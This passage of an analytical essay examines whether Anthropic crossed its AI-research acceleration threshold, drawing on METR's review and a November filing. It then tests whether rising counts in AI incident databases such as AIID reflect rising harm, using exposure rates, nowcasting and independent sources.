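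The policy allows two routes. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to that. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, defined as two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase and that the trend will lead to even more acceleration.

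The same threshold, at nearly the same time, can therefore count as reached or not:

| What the tracker counts | Reached? |
|---|---|
| A released model that could replace the research staff | No |
| A judgement that Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold | No, but uncertain |
| An observed doubling, according to Anthropic's August risk report | No, the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2" |
| An observed doubling, according to METR's review of that report | Borderline, at 1.97 |
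| An expected doubling, according to the November filing | Yes |

METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated the 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean toward thinking it had not. A tracker could therefore date the crossing to July or November, or not record it at all.

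According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch's index and looks for acceleration in the ratio of two slopes. Epoch's public data give a ratio of 1.85 with one baseline and 2.2 with the other, so a rule that required only a doubling would give opposite answers. A result this close to 2 also depends on how Anthropic measures progress. Anthropic's test is stricter than a doubling, since the company also has to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power, which no index can measure.

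Including expectations makes sense because benchmark trends describe models whose research is already complete, so a company that waited for them to show a doubling would act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic expects to cause the doubling, or when.

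Trackers could also miss the event. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a database that relied on those sources would still show the threshold as unmet. A database built from the filings would need to record whether each determination concerns a model or the whole company, and whether it describes something observed or expected. It would also need a rule for what happens to the count if the expected models don't arrive.

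## Testing whether reported AI harm is rising

In January 2026 Booth wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The figures come from AIID and show that it holds many more records than it used to. Two further claims, that AI is harming more people and that it has become more dangerous to use, each need their own evidence, though many readers will infer one or the other from these figures. Six tests can help assess the claims, but public data are good enough for only some of the tests.

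### One definition and one vintage

A fair count applies the same rules to every year and gives every year the same time to collect late cases. AIID last rewrote its rules in October 2026, too late to affect the published totals, which rose from about 93 incidents in 2022 to 362 in 2025, or 57% a year.

The year 2022 is a poor starting point for measuring growth. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that AIID took in fewer reports that year, which they attributed to limited data collection rather than a real fall in incidents. If AIID missed a third of the cases it would normally have found, the 2022 figure should be about 140, and growth to 2025 drops to 37% a year. Growth from the 149 incidents of 2023 is 56% a year, so the steep rise doesn't depend on starting from 2022.

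Late additions also change measured growth. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026. Of the first 122, 72 have a 2026 date, 37 have a 2025 date, three have no date, and ten have a date between 2020 and 2024, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. The AI Index had already published its figure of 362 for 2025, so these three months of additions raised that total by at least a tenth, while adding only a handful to 2024. If nothing else had changed, growth in 2025 would now be about 68% instead of 55%.

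That comparison inflates 2025 relative to 2024, because editors find more cases from the recent past. A fair comparison would use the 2024 total as it stood in July 2025. Late additions clearly change the size of the rise, but they would eliminate it only if they were very numerous and nearly all dated to earlier years.

### Cases that are hard to miss

Newspapers probably report a death linked to AI more consistently than an embarrassing chatbot reply, so a count of serious cases should depend less on changes in media interest. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the OECD's monitor they found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most of the increase was repeated coverage. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three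 for 2025.

AIID had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. Both databases show an increase, but the numbers are too small to draw much of a conclusion. If eight cases were equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in 2025 about one time in seven. Reporting may also have changed, since lawsuits over such deaths drew a lot of attention in this period. Atherton's summer batch alone added seven chatbot records with 2025 dates, though not all of them involve self-harm.

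Court records are another option. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, counted 173 lawsuits over generative AI filed from 2023 to 2025, and the yearly number roughly tripled. The number of lawsuits doesn't depend on journalists, but it does depend on how many lawyers think these cases are worth bringing, and a filed suit is only an allegation. Counting judgments would avoid relying on allegations, but courts take years, so the count would miss the most recent harms.

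### A second source

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* presents the OECD monitor's trend as similar to AIID's. But Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the monitor's average at about 330 a month in 2025, and the average for the six months to January 2026 was 326. If both averages count the same things, the OECD series was flat through 2025, before its January 2026 peak. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, so its later figures can't be reliably compared with those from earlier years. Both databases also collect news stories, so even if their trends matched perfectly, the cause might only be more press coverage of AI.

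The crime survey in England and Wales was a good check on police records because it never used them. The closest equivalent for AI is a California rule that requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at most, which is not distinguishable from zero.

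The weak monthly correlation between AIID and the state's collision reports is partly due to small counts, since AIID never had more than four such incidents in a month. If the state received an average of eight reports a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the press picked up a random tenth of them, the correlation would be only about 0.5, even if journalists never changed their habits. The actual correlation is well below that. AIID also missed three of the five dates at which the official series shifted, including one in April 2020 that probably reflects the pandemic. AIID could still match the official series over several years, but the poor monthly match gives no reason to expect that.

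### How hard the editors were looking

Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. The editors' own searching also affects the count. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched local coverage and then worked backward in time. Fifteen of the 148 summer records concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton's spring *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers 109 new records, reflects extra searching of Balkan and Southeastern European news.

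These searches correct a known bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, lists among its limitations that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors. But correcting a bias partway through a series raises the share of incidents reported, which raises the count. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has the same problem because one independent research site supplies its largest block of records.

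AIID's figures would instead understate the rise in AI harm if under-reporting is growing. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press loses interest in AI failures as they become routine, and that this growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of extra attention. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain any written record of harm that a company keeps (McGregor 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). None of these studies estimates what share of AI harm goes unrecorded, so their numbers can't settle the question.

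A partial test is possible because the AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes its submitters, their activity by day and the outlets behind its reports. A researcher could count only incidents from outlets that AIID had used in every year since 2022. If that count rose more slowly than the total, the difference would come from new sources. The total could also be too low if a large rise in harm produced more reports than the editors had time to process. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget.

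### Dividing by use

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate, and ChatGPT's weekly users are an easy first choice. Mengesha and colleagues give user figures for January 2024, January 2025 and December 2025, which are close enough to the ends of the three years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
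| AIID incidents | 149 | 233 | 362 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users around year-end | 140 million | 300 million | about 850 million |
| Incidents per million users | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Incidents rose 56% in 2024, but incidents per user fell 27%. The fall would be 48% if the starting user count were 100 million, the figure Tech.eu gave for 2023, so the result depends on which month's user count is the starting point.

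The larger problem is that most of these incidents have little to do with ChatGPT's users. A scammer with a free face-swapping tool can target thousands of people who have never opened a chatbot. People whom police wrongly arrest after a facial recognition match didn't use the system, so a sensible denominator there would be the number of searches police run. User numbers also grew sixfold in two years, so dividing by them would make any harm that grew more slowly appear to fall, even one unrelated to AI.

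The same objection applies to the most ambitious attempt so far. Trout and colleagues averaged AIID's generative AI incidents, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of abuse into one index. This index grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while their usage index grew 19-fold, so the ratio fell by 80%. The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions when they removed every combination of one or two series. This is weaker support than it seems, because nearly any count falls when divided by something that grew 19-fold. The comparison that best matches harm with use covers OpenAI alone. Its moderation actions and abuse reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate fell by about 12%. Better detection inflates the count of actions and reports, so the true fall may be larger.

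Miles are the right denominator for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed flat from December 2020 to November 2024 while the rate per million autonomous miles declined. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, told a US government workshop that these cars are getting safer per mile. That may well be true, but a trend as strong as the one in this data would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

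For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated both the number of conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning and the number that went badly. They applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations to estimated US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied the share of bad responses by ChatGPT's default model, which they put at 60% until July 2025 and 8% by October. The estimated number of conversations that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

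All of the fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's own tests rather than the incident databases. Those tests used especially difficult conversations, so the totals in millions are probably too high. With rough allowances for error, the method gave a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both were growing. The remaining 32% was too uncertain to classify.

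### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Recorded cases of a disease rise when doctors test more people, so health agencies have long had to work with counts like AIID's. Simon Mylius, who built the MIT incident tracker, has worked with AIID and the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce to adapt health agencies' methods to AI incidents. The studies by Abraham and Mengesha come from that work.

Abraham and colleagues make three corrections. The first is for delay, and epidemiologists call it nowcasting:

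*Estimated incidents in a month = incidents reported so far ÷ share normally reported by now*

The fitted curve for self-driving cars implies that half of incidents reach the press within about 17 days, but a quarter take more than three months. If three incidents from a month have been reported 90 days later, the estimated total is 3 ÷ 0.74, or about four. This assumes that delays follow a stable pattern, and a search like the one in Kosovo would disrupt that pattern. The second correction divides by exposure, and the third uses Google searches to remove the effect of swings in public attention.

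They tried all three on 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts deepfake attempts, so they instead used the number of GitHub stars, or bookmarks, that programmers gave eight open-source tools. They halved each star's weight every two years. The raw count rose sharply in 2023, but the corrected series jumped in March 2022 and then stayed at about the same level for 43 months. On this evidence, the risk from deepfakes is higher than it was before 2022 but has not kept rising.

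The result held when they changed the settings, but every version relied on the same stars, which measure programmers' interest, not criminal activity. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks because attackers don't report what they do and failed attempts go unrecorded.

Abraham and colleagues don't think the statistics are enough on their own. They argue that experts can interpret AIID's records using what they know about an industry, and as an example they pick out Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They already knew this history, so it wasn't a blind test. McGregor, one of the team, told the workshop that nowcasting was possible, "but also super hard".

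### One category or all of them

The rise in reported harm is uneven across categories. Booth used the MIT tracker's categories to show that reports of malicious use grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Classifier errors are unlikely to explain a rise that large in such a common category. Deepfakes account for a large part of the rise. AIID had few of them before 2023, and they make up roughly two-fifths of its incidents since then.

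This makes the exposure problem worse, because the category with the most growth has no usable denominator. Cars and chatbots have better denominators, and their estimated rates are falling, though neither estimate is firm.

| Test | Does the claim of a steep rise pass? |
|---|---|
| One definition, one vintage | Yes, for the number of records, though the exact rate is uncertain |
| Deaths and other serious cases | Unclear, since the counts rise but are tiny |
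| Independent source | No support: the OECD series was flat in 2025, and official crash reports barely match AIID |
| Reporting effort | Only partly testable, and part of the rise comes from extra searching |
| Exposure | No for harm per use of cars and chatbots, on weak data; impossible to run for scams |
| Spread across categories | No, since the rise is mostly in malicious use |

### Rates and warnings

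Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present AIID's counts as comparative safety rates "without a defensible exposure denominator". Others think imperfect counts are still worth acting on. Abraham and colleagues point out that governments had to respond to COVID-19 before anyone had reliable case numbers, and did so by judging which phase the epidemic was in. Mengesha and colleagues correctly add that comparing two years cancels out any bias that is the same in both, but the Kosovo and Balkan searches show that AIID's coverage changed.

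The two positions are compatible, and McGregor has co-written papers on both sides. Counts can be enough for a warning, because a regulator who sees the first few cases of a new kind of harm can investigate without knowing the rate. But counts alone can't show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use, or that one company's products are safer than another's.

In practice, readers don't distinguish a rise in reports from a rise in harm. In early 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline cited a "study" finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to be careful with such declarations, while McGregor's June post lists the Guardian article among AIID's achievements. AIID was probably right that such fraud was increasing, but it had no figure for how many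 scams criminals were attempting.
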